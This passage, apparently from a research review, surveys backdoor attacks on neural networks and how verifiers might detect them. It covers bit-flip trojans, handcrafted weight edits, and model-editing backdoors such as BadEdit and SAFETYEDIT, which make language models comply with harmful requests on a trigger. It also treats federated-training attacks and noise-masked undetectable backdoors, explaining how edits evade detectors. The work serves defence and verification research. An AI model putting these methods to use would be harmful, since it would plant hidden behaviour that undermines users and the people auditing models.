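No one appears to have published a repeat of the original experiment, with projected gradient descent and a fixed ε, on a language model in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for trained backdoors of known size still comes mainly from small image and text classifiers, and from attackers who had data. Garg and colleagues assumed access to the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues managed with 640 images, but when they had only 64 film reviews, plain fine-tuning cut the clean accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from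 93.59% to 78.91%, and anchoring raised it only to 84.85%.

Each of these sizes is what a particular method needed, so a better method might need a smaller change. A dishonest trainer can also prepare the network in advance so that a small change is enough to activate the backdoor. Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to ignore its trigger until someone applied a secret change to five of its weights, which raised attack success from 8.66% to 98.38%.

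The most important gap is that neither Garg and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues repeated the clean training run to measure how far training noise alone would move the weights. In *Proof-of-Learning*, a full repeat of the ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and batches ended 0.955 times as far from the original as independently trained models are from each other. That distance is about 29 times the size of the backdoor's weight change at ε = 0.005.

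## Bit flips and other backdoors made from a few large changes

Garg and colleagues moved nearly every weight in a network by a few thousandths, but an attacker can also build a backdoor by changing a handful of weights, or just one, by much more. Most research on such sparse changes concerns attackers who corrupt a model in a computer's memory after its release. These attackers can't rewrite the weights freely, so they rely on physical faults in the memory chip, each of which flips one stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The damage from a bit flip depends heavily on which bit it hits.

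### What one bit can do to a weight

A full-precision weight takes up 32 bits. The first gives the sign, the next eight the exponent, and the last 23 the mantissa, a fraction between 0 and 1. The value is:

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, use the weight 0.75 as an example. Its exponent bits are 01111110, which is binary for 126, and its mantissa is 0.5, so the formula gives 2⁻¹ × 1.5 = 0.75. Here is what a single flip does to it:

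| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| First exponent bit | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
| Last exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Second mantissa bit | 0.875 |
| Last mantissa bit | about 0.75000006 |

Flipping the last exponent bit raises the exponent from 126 to 127, which doubles the weight. Flipping the first exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

Many deployed models are quantized, meaning they store each weight as a small whole number, often from −128 to 127, that is multiplied by a scale factor for the layer. If the scale factor is 0.01, flipping the highest bit changes the weight by 1.28 and flipping the lowest by 0.01. A single flip can't take the weight outside the layer's range, so it does less damage than it can in a 32-bit model.

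### From 84 flips to one

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced the first backdoor of this kind, the Targeted Bit Trojan. The attack assumes an attacker who knows all the weights, has a small batch of test images but no training data, and can flip any bit. It changes only the last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the outputs of internal units. The attack first finds the units with the most influence on the target class and optimizes a trigger that makes them produce large outputs. It then adjusts the weights between those units and the target class.

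One attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 flipped 84 of the model's 88 million bits, which changed 24 weights. The attack success rate was 91.93%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.28%, a loss that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. With 413 flips in 97 weights, the success rate was 93.23% and clean accuracy was 89.09%.

However, an attacker can't flip every bit. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* that only 0.036% of the cells in one memory sample could flip. Computers divide memory into small pages, and the attacker needs a page where the cells that can flip line up with the target bits. They estimated that a 128-megabyte sample almost certainly contains a match for one target bit, but has only a 3% chance of containing a match for two bits in the same page and a 0.003% chance for three.

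This is a serious problem for the Targeted Bit Trojan, because the whole last layer of a small network fits in one page. When Tol and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-20, only one of its 44 flips was possible, and the success rate dropped from 95.43% to 4.71%. Their own attack spreads the flips over the whole network, with at most one per page, and optimizes the trigger at the same time. It needed to flip only 10 of the ResNet-20's 2.2 million bits. In theory, the attack succeeded 94.62% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 91.78% to 91.24%. On real memory, the success rate was 92.67% and clean accuracy was 89.04%. Larger models needed far more flips. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, needed 1,475, and its clean accuracy on real memory fell from 76.13% to 68.94%.

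Li, Meng and colleagues reduced the number of bit flips to one with an attack called OneFlip, which works on 32-bit models. They chose the bit first and then optimized a trigger to suit it. Flipping the first exponent bit would break the model, and flipping a mantissa bit would change too little, so they looked for last-layer weights that flipping another exponent bit would raise to between 1 and 2, much larger than most weights in that layer. In their example, the flip raises a weight from 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger raises the output of the unit feeding it from 0.1 to 10. The unit then adds 15 to the target class's score. On an ordinary image, the flip increases that score by only 0.075.

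On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OneFlip had a 99.96% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Both the trigger and the bit flip were necessary, since the trigger alone succeeded on 14.26% of images and the flip alone on 10.24%, close to the 10% expected by chance. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the idea to quantized models, with an average success rate of 98.9%.

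### Unintended flips in real memory

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ROBBIN* that these counts include only the flips the attacker wants. A disturbance strong enough to flip the target bit also flips other weak cells nearby, and their locations differ from chip to chip. In a 32-bit model, one accidental flip in an exponent can ruin the network.

They tested the earlier attacks on three memory modules. OneFlip worked well against a ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the other two, its success rate was 83.2% and 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.21% to 77.7% and 64.2%, respectively. Against VGG-16, a larger image classifier, clean accuracy fell from 93.34% to 52.5% in the worst case. The attack by Tol and colleagues preserved the accuracy of an 8-bit VGG-16 but succeeded on only about 63% of triggered images, and on one module it caused 3,409 flips.

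The criticism applies more to OneFlip than to the earlier attack. Tol and colleagues measured about four unintended flips per target page and argued that these do little harm in a quantized model, but they didn't design the backdoor around them. The comparison may also be unfair to OneFlip, because Roy and colleagues gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same place, while the original OneFlip attack let the optimizer shape the trigger across the whole image.

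Roy and colleagues' own attack, ROBBIN, starts from a map of the chip's weak cells and chooses locations for the weights so that all the resulting flips together produce the backdoor. On an 8-bit ResNet-20, it used 70 to 86 flips, depending on which of three modules it attacked. Its success rate was about 90% on each module, and clean accuracy averaged 85.4%.

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier | Model | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
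|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 84 | 91.9% | 82.28% | 91.93% |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 413 | 91.9% | 89.09% | 93.23% |
| Don't Knock, as designed | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 10 | 91.78% | 91.24% | 94.62% |
| Don't Knock, on real memory | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 10, plus unintended flips | 91.78% | 89.04% | 92.67% |
| OneFlip | ResNet-18, 32-bit | 1 | 87.45% | 87.44% | 99.96% |
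| ROBBIN, on real memory | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70 to 86 | 90.73% | about 85.4% | about 90% |

Much of ROBBIN's success comes from its trigger alone. With the weights unchanged, the trigger fooled the 8-bit ResNet-20 on 62% of images and the 32-bit version on 49%. On the module where Roy and colleagues made this comparison, the full attack reached 95% and 90%, so the bit flips added only 33 and 41 percentage points.

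### Handcrafted backdoors and edited language models

An attacker who controls the model file, such as a dishonest trainer, can change a weight from 0.75 to 1.5 directly, without causing a physical fault or risking unintended bit flips. For this attacker, the bit-flip papers matter mainly because they show how few weights need to change.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, considered a company that trains a model for a client and then edits selected weights directly. They looked for units that matter little for classifying ordinary images, changed the weights so that these units respond strongly to the trigger, and connected them to the target class. Across four datasets, the backdoors succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by at most about three percentage points. In a small CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy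 fell from 92% to 91%, and the backdoor succeeded on 99% of images with a plain square trigger.

Hong and colleagues note that a defender can erase small weight changes by adding random noise or fine-tuning, while large changes stand out as unusual values. They therefore made edits large enough to survive but kept the new filter weights below the largest weight already in each layer. These backdoors remained more than 98% effective after the defender added noise or clipped extreme weights, and a statistical analysis of the weights did not reliably identify the edited models. To resist fine-tuning, the researchers also kept the edited units almost inactive on clean images, because an inactive unit passes back no gradient, so training doesn't change its weights.

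Their statistical test examines only the suspect file. A verifier with reference weights has a much easier task. If an attacker changes a weight from −0.2 to 0.6 in a layer whose largest weight is 0.8, nothing looks odd in the file, but the difference from the reference is 0.8. (Möller and colleagues showed that edits can also be made to take effect only on certain processors.)

A common way to backdoor language models is to adapt methods for correcting individual facts. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that turns an input vector k, the key, into an output vector v = Wk. It searches for a change Δ to W that gives the trigger's key a new output while leaving other outputs nearly the same.

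A rank-one edit adds a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single vector. It can change a layer's output for the trigger while leaving the output for some other inputs unchanged. For example, suppose the trigger's key is k = (1, 2) and the attacker wants to add (5, 0) to its output. The matrix Δ with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0) does this, because 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. For an input at right angles to k, such as (2, −1), Δ adds nothing, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Real inputs are not all at right angles to the trigger's key, so BadEdit uses statistics on the layer's usual inputs to limit how much the edit changes their outputs. It also combines several keys, because the trigger's representation varies with the surrounding text.

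BadEdit needed 15 example sentences and two minutes to backdoor GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights. It edited about 31 million of them, or 2%, in three layers. When the made-up word "tq" appeared in a film review, the edited model always classified the review as negative. Accuracy on reviews without "tq" stayed at 57.80%, but this is a weak test because guessing between two classes would give about 50%. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the original model scored 86.12% and the edited one 86.08%, and the attack still succeeded every time.

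Later editing attacks make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. The model may start to comply and then go back to refusing, a weakness that *DualEdit* (2025) addresses. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) targets the model's internal states instead of its first output words. It merges its rank-one edits into the existing weights, so the model needs no extra components that an inspector could spot. *TFL* (2026) mentions PrisonBreak, a bit-flip attack on language models that bypasses safety training with fewer than 25 flips, but this is not a backdoor if it works without a trigger.

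### Total distance, largest difference and hash

Changing a few weights by a large amount can greatly increase the largest difference between two sets of weights while barely changing their L2 distance. Suppose a verifier recomputes the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, and honest differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002. The L2 distance is then 0.002 × √11,000,000, or about 6.633, and the largest difference is likely to be about 0.011. If the trainer changes one weight from 0.75 to 1.5, as in OneFlip, the largest difference rises to about 0.75, but the L2 distance rises only to about √(6.633² + 0.75²), or 6.68.

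| Comparison with the recomputed weights | Threshold | Honest model | One weight changed by 0.75 | Every weight also moved by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total L2 distance | 7 | 6.63, passes | 6.68, passes | about 17.9, fails |
| Largest single difference | 0.02 | about 0.011, passes | about 0.75, fails | at most about 0.016, passes |

The single edit increases the total distance by less than 1% but makes the largest difference almost 70 times as large. The last column shows the opposite case, where a change spread across many weights, like the one Garg and colleagues made, passes the largest-difference test but fails the total-distance test. A verifier should therefore apply both tests, which takes almost no extra work.

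The L2 test becomes weaker against sparse changes as models grow. If noise per weight stays the same, the honest distance increases with the square root of the number of weights, while OneFlip's change stays the same size. Every flip OneFlip uses leaves the weight between 1 and 2, having moved it by at least 0.5 and less than 2. Even the largest flip is below the L2 distance of 2.3 for Garg and colleagues' ResNet-20 backdoor at ε = 0.005. A strict enough L2 threshold can still catch such a flip, since a change of 0.75 is about ten times the one-step replay error of 0.07 from *Proof-of-Learning*.

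The largest-difference test also has limits. BadEdit concentrates its edits in a few layers but spreads them over whole matrices. An L2 change of 0.75 spread evenly over 31 million weights would move each one by only 0.00013. Measuring each layer separately would help, because the noise in the untouched layers would no longer hide the edit.

Looking for one large difference works well when the verifier replays a few steps, but may fail when the verifier repeats the whole run. In *Proof-of-Learning*, a full repeat of a ResNet-20 run ended about 68 away from the original, an average of roughly 0.13 per weight. If those differences followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 0.6. Real differences vary between layers, so some differences from honest training could easily exceed 0.75.

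A hash can confirm that the weights a service uses are identical to the ones the developer released, but it can't replace either test.

### Changes made after release

A hash reveals a bit flip only if it is computed from the altered copy. Attacks that flip bits in memory leave the stored file unchanged, so the file still matches its published hash and would still pass any comparison with a repeated training run. Tol and colleagues point out that the operating system doesn't detect the change either, because no program wrote to the file. The operating system therefore keeps supplying the altered copy from memory.

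Reloading the model from disk removes the backdoor and the evidence of it. Roy and colleagues warn that an auditor who loads a fresh copy will examine a clean model, whichever detector they use. The auditor has to check the copy that is answering users' requests.

A service can detect flipped bits by hashing the weights in memory at regular intervals. Li, Meng and colleagues object that the attacker can flip a bit between checks, and that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth. Both points are true, but the checks are still useful. If a service checks every ten minutes, a flip that stays in place can do harm for at most ten minutes, though that may be long enough for an attacker who needs only one triggered input.

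Other defences try to stop the flip or limit its effect. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that can repair some faults. This makes the attack harder, but Tol and colleagues cite work that gets around it. They also judged that some defences built into the model were ineffective, while others were slow or reduced accuracy. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites more recent defences designed specifically for bit flips, including NeuroPots and BitShield.

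Roy and colleagues suggest keeping model weights out of memory pages with known weak cells. In their test, this brought the 32-bit ResNet-20's clean accuracy back from 85% to 91% and reduced the attack's effect to that of the trigger without any bit flips. It also made between 7.1% and 60.9% of pages unavailable for weights, depending on which of their three memory modules was used.

Retraining the model changes the weights an attacker planned to alter, but it isn't a reliable defence. After Li, Meng and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 model for five passes through the data, an attacker who also tried neighbouring bits succeeded on only 13% of images on average, but the best combination of weight and trigger still succeeded on 99.88%.

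A bit flip in the final stage of training would end up in the saved model. The developer would then unknowingly release the backdoor, and the published hash would match the corrupted file. A verifier who replayed the last steps from a clean checkpoint could still find the flip, because one weight would differ by far more than rounding can explain.

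## Malicious updates kept within the spread of honest ones

A single weight that moves too far is easy to find by comparing it with a reference. When many computers train a model together, an attacker can avoid detection by making small changes at every step, each within the normal variation among honest participants' updates. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that such changes can plant a backdoor. Its attack is the closest early precedent for hiding a backdoor in honest variation.

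### Why servers discard outlying updates

In shared training, a central server sends the current weights to a group of workers. Each worker trains on its own part of the data and sends back an update, and the server combines the updates before starting the next round. The simplest method is to average them, but one malicious worker can move the average anywhere by sending a large enough update. Researchers call such workers Byzantine, a general term for network participants that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

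The server can't recompute an update, because it doesn't have the worker's data. It can only compare the updates with one another and discard those that look odd. Baruch and colleagues tested three filters that do this:

- Trimmed mean treats each weight separately and averages only the values nearest the median.
- Krum keeps one worker's entire update, choosing the one that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.
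- Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of workers, then takes the trimmed mean of that group.

All three rely on the assumption that an update has to be far from the honest ones to do harm.

### Two malicious values among five honest ones

Suppose five honest workers propose changes of −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4 to one weight, in thousandths. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If two malicious workers both propose −100, Krum selects an honest value.

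Now suppose the two malicious workers both propose −1, one standard deviation below the honest mean. With seven workers in total, Krum scores each value by adding up its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then picks the value with the lowest score. The neighbours of −1 are the other −1, −2 and 0, so its score is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The best honest value, 0, scores 3. Krum therefore picks −1, which moves the weight in the direction opposite to the honest mean. Without any filter, the average of all seven values would have been about 0.43, which has the right sign.

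The attack works because honest updates vary so much. Each worker computes its update from different examples, and no honest update is close to the mean in all of a network's thousands or millions of weights. If malicious workers all send the same slightly shifted mean, their update can look more typical than any honest one.

Baruch and colleagues also worked out how far malicious workers can safely shift an update. The malicious workers need enough honest workers further out on the same side to form a majority with them. With 12 malicious workers among 51, they need 14 honest ones to make 26. If the honest values follow a bell curve, 14 of the 39 will typically lie more than about 0.36 standard deviations above the mean, so the malicious workers can shift each weight by that much. When the data is divided at random, they can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own shares,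 without seeing the honest updates.

### Backdoor success and clean accuracy

To plant a backdoor, the malicious workers train on triggered images with a loss that also penalizes distance from the estimated mean. They then apply a projection that limits each weight's movement to a multiple of its standard deviation, so weights on which honest workers disagree more can move further. Garg and colleagues used a similar projection a year later, but did not scale the limits by standard deviation.

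The experiments used 51 workers, of which 12, or almost 24%, were malicious. One small network classified MNIST handwritten digits, and another classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5 square in the upper left corner, and the malicious workers shifted each weight by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

| How the server combined updates | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, MNIST | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
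|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

The filters made the backdoor much more effective because they discarded many of the 39 honest updates that diluted the malicious ones in a plain average. Plain averaging is still unsafe, though. When Baruch and colleagues allowed shifts of one standard deviation on MNIST and gave the backdoor more weight in the loss, the attack also succeeded every time against a plain average, with 95.6% clean accuracy.

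*A Little Is Enough* claims that the backdoor did not hurt accuracy. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points under the filters. The paper argues that a server training a new model wouldn't know what accuracy to expect, which is reasonable, but a verifier who repeats the training would know. The published abstract adds a third dataset, CIFAR-100, and acknowledges that the backdoor reduced accuracy there.

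A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, also objected that three models on small datasets, all with the same arrangement of workers, were too few to validate an attack. The same reviewer pointed out that the claim to defeat all existing defences left out DRACO, which gives workers redundant computations and does not depend on what the attackers send. I think the central finding holds despite these objections, because it requires only one realistic case in which the spread of honest updates is wide enough to hide a harmful shift.

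### Small biases add up

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations matters because the attacker repeats it. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains that the random errors in honest updates partly cancel over many rounds, while a bias that always points the same way accumulates.

Suppose the random error in a worker's update has a standard deviation of σ and is independent from round to round. After T rounds, the errors add up to about σ√T, while a constant bias of 0.2σ adds up to 0.2σT.

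| Rounds | Typical total of random errors | Total bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 0.2σ |
| 25 | 5σ | 5σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 20σ |
| 10,000 | 100σ | 2,000σ |

In a single round, the bias is a fifth of the noise. The accumulated bias equals the accumulated noise after 25 rounds and is twenty times as large after 10,000.

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation directly in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*. They first measured the cosine similarity between the malicious shifts in consecutive rounds, where 1 means exactly the same direction. On CIFAR-10, it averaged at least 0.94. They then reversed the shift in every other round while keeping its size the same. The model trained normally, even though the server was using a trimmed mean, which the ordinary attack defeats. This is good evidence that the harm comes from the shifts' consistent direction.

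### Defences that remember earlier rounds

All three filters that Baruch and colleagues tested look at each round separately. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a server can't fix this with a cleverer filter if it keeps no record of which worker sent what. For any such method with enough workers, there are simple training problems where the expected error stays at least on the order of

δσ² / μ,

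where δ is the malicious share of workers, σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ describes how sharply the loss curves. More rounds don't reduce this error. The proof also shows why workers need fixed identities, since a history is useless if the attacker can control different workers in each round.

Their own defence has two parts. With worker momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its updates:

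mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ,

where gᵢ is the worker's latest gradient and β sets how long the memory is. If β is 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds and shrinks the random error to a tenth of its size or less. A bias of 0.2σ doesn't shrink, so it now lies at least two standard deviations from the honest mean. The attacker can reduce the bias to match the narrower spread, but then does less harm.

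The other part is centered clipping, where the server takes the difference between each update and the previous round's combined update. It shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ, keeping the direction, and then averages the results. In tests with 5 malicious workers among 25, all the filters lost considerable accuracy without momentum. With momentum, centered clipping nearly matched the accuracy of training without an attack.

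Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, keep a running sum of each worker's gradients and remove any worker whose sum is too far from a typical one. Honest sums drift apart in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, so the threshold can grow slowly enough to expose a constant bias. When 4 of 10 workers used the attack from *A Little Is Enough* to damage a CIFAR-10 model, this defence kept accuracy at about 92%, while defences that ignored past gradients scored between 21% and 33%.

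An attacker who knows the threshold can stay under it. When the malicious workers sent honest gradients with the sign reversed and the size cut to 60%, the defence caught none of the workers, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.3%. At 70%, the defence started to catch some of them, and accuracy recovered. The defence therefore limits the total harm but doesn't always identify the malicious workers.

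However, these experiments measured only damage to ordinary accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as a separate, open problem. An attacker who wants to change the model's answers only when a trigger is present may need much less total bias than one who wants to ruin the model's accuracy, so a limit that protects accuracy could still allow a backdoor.

### What newer attacks and proofs change

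Özfatura and colleagues found a way around centered clipping. The server broadcasts its combined result, so attackers can work out the centre it will use for clipping in the next round. They place their updates near that centre and push at right angles to it. In one test, the malicious updates were closer in direction to the previous combined update than the honest average was, so the honest average looked more like the outlier. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut accuracy by almost 35% even with β at 0.99. Momentum can help this attacker because it makes the centre move slowly and keeps successive malicious pushes aligned. The researchers propose clipping workers' updates in small, partly random groups, with a new centre for each group. Combined with momentum, this brought accuracy close to normal.

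Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, divide the error that malicious workers can cause into a part that comes from random noise and a part that comes from lasting differences between the workers' data. Momentum, which averages each worker's updates over time, removes the noise part. They prove that no method in the class they study can avoid the other part, with or without momentum. If one hospital's patients always differ from another's, its honest updates will always be biased in some direction, and averaging over time only makes that bias clearer. A malicious bias can stay hidden among such differences throughout training.

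Histories are also harder to use when only some workers take part in each round, because a round may happen to have a malicious majority. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) addresses this by also using stored information about absent workers.

A small test in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (September 2026) supports using running sums. One malicious worker weakened its gradients by a fixed proportion α. The method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues removed it whenever α was at least 0.3, after 28 rounds at 0.3 and after 10 at 0.8. Krum never removed it and often selected its update.

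### What carries over to a single trainer

A verifier who repeats one trainer's run also has to accept some variation, which can hide tampering. *(A)iSpy* (2026) gives an example from ordinary training, where malicious software adds small random noise to the gradients late in the run. Accuracy falls gradually, and without a controlled comparison the drop looks like natural variation between runs. This attack sabotages the model rather than planting a backdoor, but it relies on the same uncertainty.

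A consistent bias can also add up across steps that are checked separately. Suppose a verifier accepts a difference of 0.07 at each step, the one-step replay error for ResNet-20 from *Proof-of-Learning*. A trainer who shifted the weights by that much in the same direction every step would cover 2.3, the size of Garg and colleagues' backdoor at ε = 0.005, in about 33 steps if training did not counteract the shifts. Independent random errors of the same size would typically add up to only 0.4 over those steps. A verifier can therefore learn more by summing the differences as vectors, or by keeping a running total of the error it has accepted, than by checking each step alone.

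Rounding errors may not fully cancel, though. If the verifier's GPU always adds numbers in a different order from the trainer's, some of the differences could point in the same direction at every step. These would resemble the lasting differences between workers that Ruan and colleagues found could not be removed by averaging. The verifier would have to measure them on honest runs before treating a consistent direction as evidence of tampering.

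In other ways, the verifier is much better off than the server. A verifier with the data, the code and a checkpoint can compute the correct update directly, while the server has to rely on an honest majority because it doesn't know what any worker should have sent.

Honest variation is also far smaller in replay than between workers. Workers' updates differ because they train on different examples, and this can change an update's direction completely. In the tests by Özfatura and colleagues, the honest average had a cosine similarity of at most 0.3 with the previous combined update, so the two were often almost at right angles. A shift of 0.2 times the standard deviation between workers would stand out against replay error. The success rates in *A Little Is Enough* therefore don't show whether a backdoor fits within replay error. A trainer facing such a check who wants as much cover as the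 malicious workers had would need another source of variation, such as Gaussian noise added to the weights.

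## A backdoor masked by Gaussian noise in the weights

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) present Sparse Backdoor, an attack that edits the weights of a trained image classifier and adds Gaussian noise to them to hide the change. They prove that, if a well-known statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient program can reliably tell the backdoored model from a harmless copy with only the noise added. For the attacks in the earlier sections, the designers could show only that particular detectors failed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) had already given a similar proof, but for much simpler networks with a single hidden layer of random weights.

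The assumed attacker uploads a model to a public library. The defender has the whole file and plenty of ordinary data, and knows how the attack works, but doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the random numbers the attacker used.

### A hidden direction through the last layers

Many image classifiers have an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of d numbers called an embedding, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the embedding into a score for each class. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, with its own column of weights. Sparse Backdoor changes only columns in the fully connected layers.

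The attack relies on a secret direction s in embedding space, a unit vector with only k nonzero entries, where k is at most about √d. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels and moves the embedding along s. The attacker also adds a multiple of s to some columns, so that their outputs respond to this movement.

Suppose an embedding has four entries and s = (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0). The attacker adds 5s = (3, 0, −4, 0) to the target class's column. An ordinary picture has the embedding (4, 1, 3, 2), so the edit changes its target-class score by 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The trigger moves the embedding by 2s, to (5.2, 1, 1.4, 2), and the edit then adds 3 × 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = 10 to that score. Real embeddings are not exactly perpendicular to s, so the edit also shifts the scores of ordinary pictures somewhat.

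If the model has several fully connected layers, the outputs that respond most strongly in one layer define the secret direction for the next. That direction is also sparse, so the attacker needs to edit only a few columns in each layer. In the last layer, the target class gets the largest positive multiple of the secret direction.

Without noise, the changes in all the edited columns of a layer would be multiples of one vector, and anyone with the original weights could spot this at once. The attacker therefore adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight in those columns. An original column w becomes

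w + η + ξs,

where η is the noise, with standard deviation τ for each weight, and ξ is a random number with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each column. The ratio θ = σ²/τ² measures how strong the hidden signal is compared with the noise.

### The Sparse PCA problem

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method of finding the directions in which data vary most. In the Sparse PCA detection problem, someone receives t lists of d random numbers and has to decide between two hypotheses:

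- Pure noise: the lists come from N(0, I), a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction.
- Noise with a hidden spike: the lists come from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), which has variance 1 + θ along an unknown direction v with k nonzero entries, and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to v.

With 10 lists of 512 numbers, k = 22 and θ = 1, the variance along v is 2, twice the normal amount. But v spreads this extra variance over 22 positions, so each has a variance of only about 1.05. An estimate of variance from 10 numbers is typically off by about 0.45, so looking at one position at a time reveals nothing. Trying every set of 22 positions would mean checking about 10³⁸ sets.

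Choudhary and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem when θ is small compared with k√(log d / t). (An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Theorists usually treat this as the meaning of "efficient".)

Nobody has proved this assumption. It rests on the planted clique problem, which is the problem of finding a group of mutual acquaintances planted in a random network. For example, if a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other, the largest group who all know one another will almost certainly have about 33 members. If 200 people are then chosen at random and all introduced to each other, an exhaustive search can in principle find them, because their group is far larger than any that arises by chance. However, the known polynomial-time algorithms need a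 group whose size is on the order of √n for n people, which is 1,000 in this case. Other researchers have shown that an efficient method for Sparse PCA, in the range where they believe it is hard, would also find planted groups too small for any known efficient algorithm.

The evidence that planted clique is hard is extensive but indirect. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for groups much smaller than √n. Their own algorithms find smaller groups than earlier algorithms of similar speed, but the size still grows in proportion to √n. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms fail below that size. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys one such family, based on low-degree polynomials,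 which includes many of the best methods for problems of this kind. Wein warns against overconfidence in the resulting conjectures. Cryptographers still build on planted clique, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) uses it for public-key encryption.

### Why detecting the backdoor is at least as hard

The proof shows how to turn any efficient backdoor detector into a method for solving Sparse PCA. For a single layer, it works like this:

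1. Take t lists from the Sparse PCA problem, without knowing whether they contain a spike.
2. Multiply each list by τ and add it to one column of a clean model.
3. If the lists were pure noise, the result is exactly a clean model with Gaussian noise. If they contained a spike, it is exactly a backdoored model, with v as the secret direction.
4. Run the detector on the result. Its verdict reveals which kind of lists they were.

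If Sparse PCA is hard, no such detector can exist. The person who runs these steps knows the original weights, so giving them to a detector wouldn't help either.

For a model with several fully connected layers, the proof starts with the noise-only model and adds the backdoor one layer at a time. A detector that can tell the first model in this series from the last must be able to tell some neighbouring pair apart. The multi-layer argument is less secure because the secret direction in each layer depends on the random multiples in the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector can't exploit this dependence because it can't recover the earlier direction. But even if the full direction is hard to recover, a detector could still get partial information about it.

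The proof also needs the noise-only model to be harmless. Choudhary and colleagues define "clean" purely by behaviour, so a model that gives the same answers as a clean model is also clean. They choose τ small enough that the noise almost never changes an answer. For example, if a picture's top class leads by 6 points and the noise moves each score by less than 3, the top class stays on top. In their tests, the noise changed between 0.03% and 2.8% of predictions. A detector that rejects backdoored models must therefore reject about as many harmless noise-only models.

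### Success rates, accuracy and fine-tuning

The experiments used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-Small). The image datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The figures are averages over ten repetitions.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success of trigger on clean model | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
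|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.6% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 28.6% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
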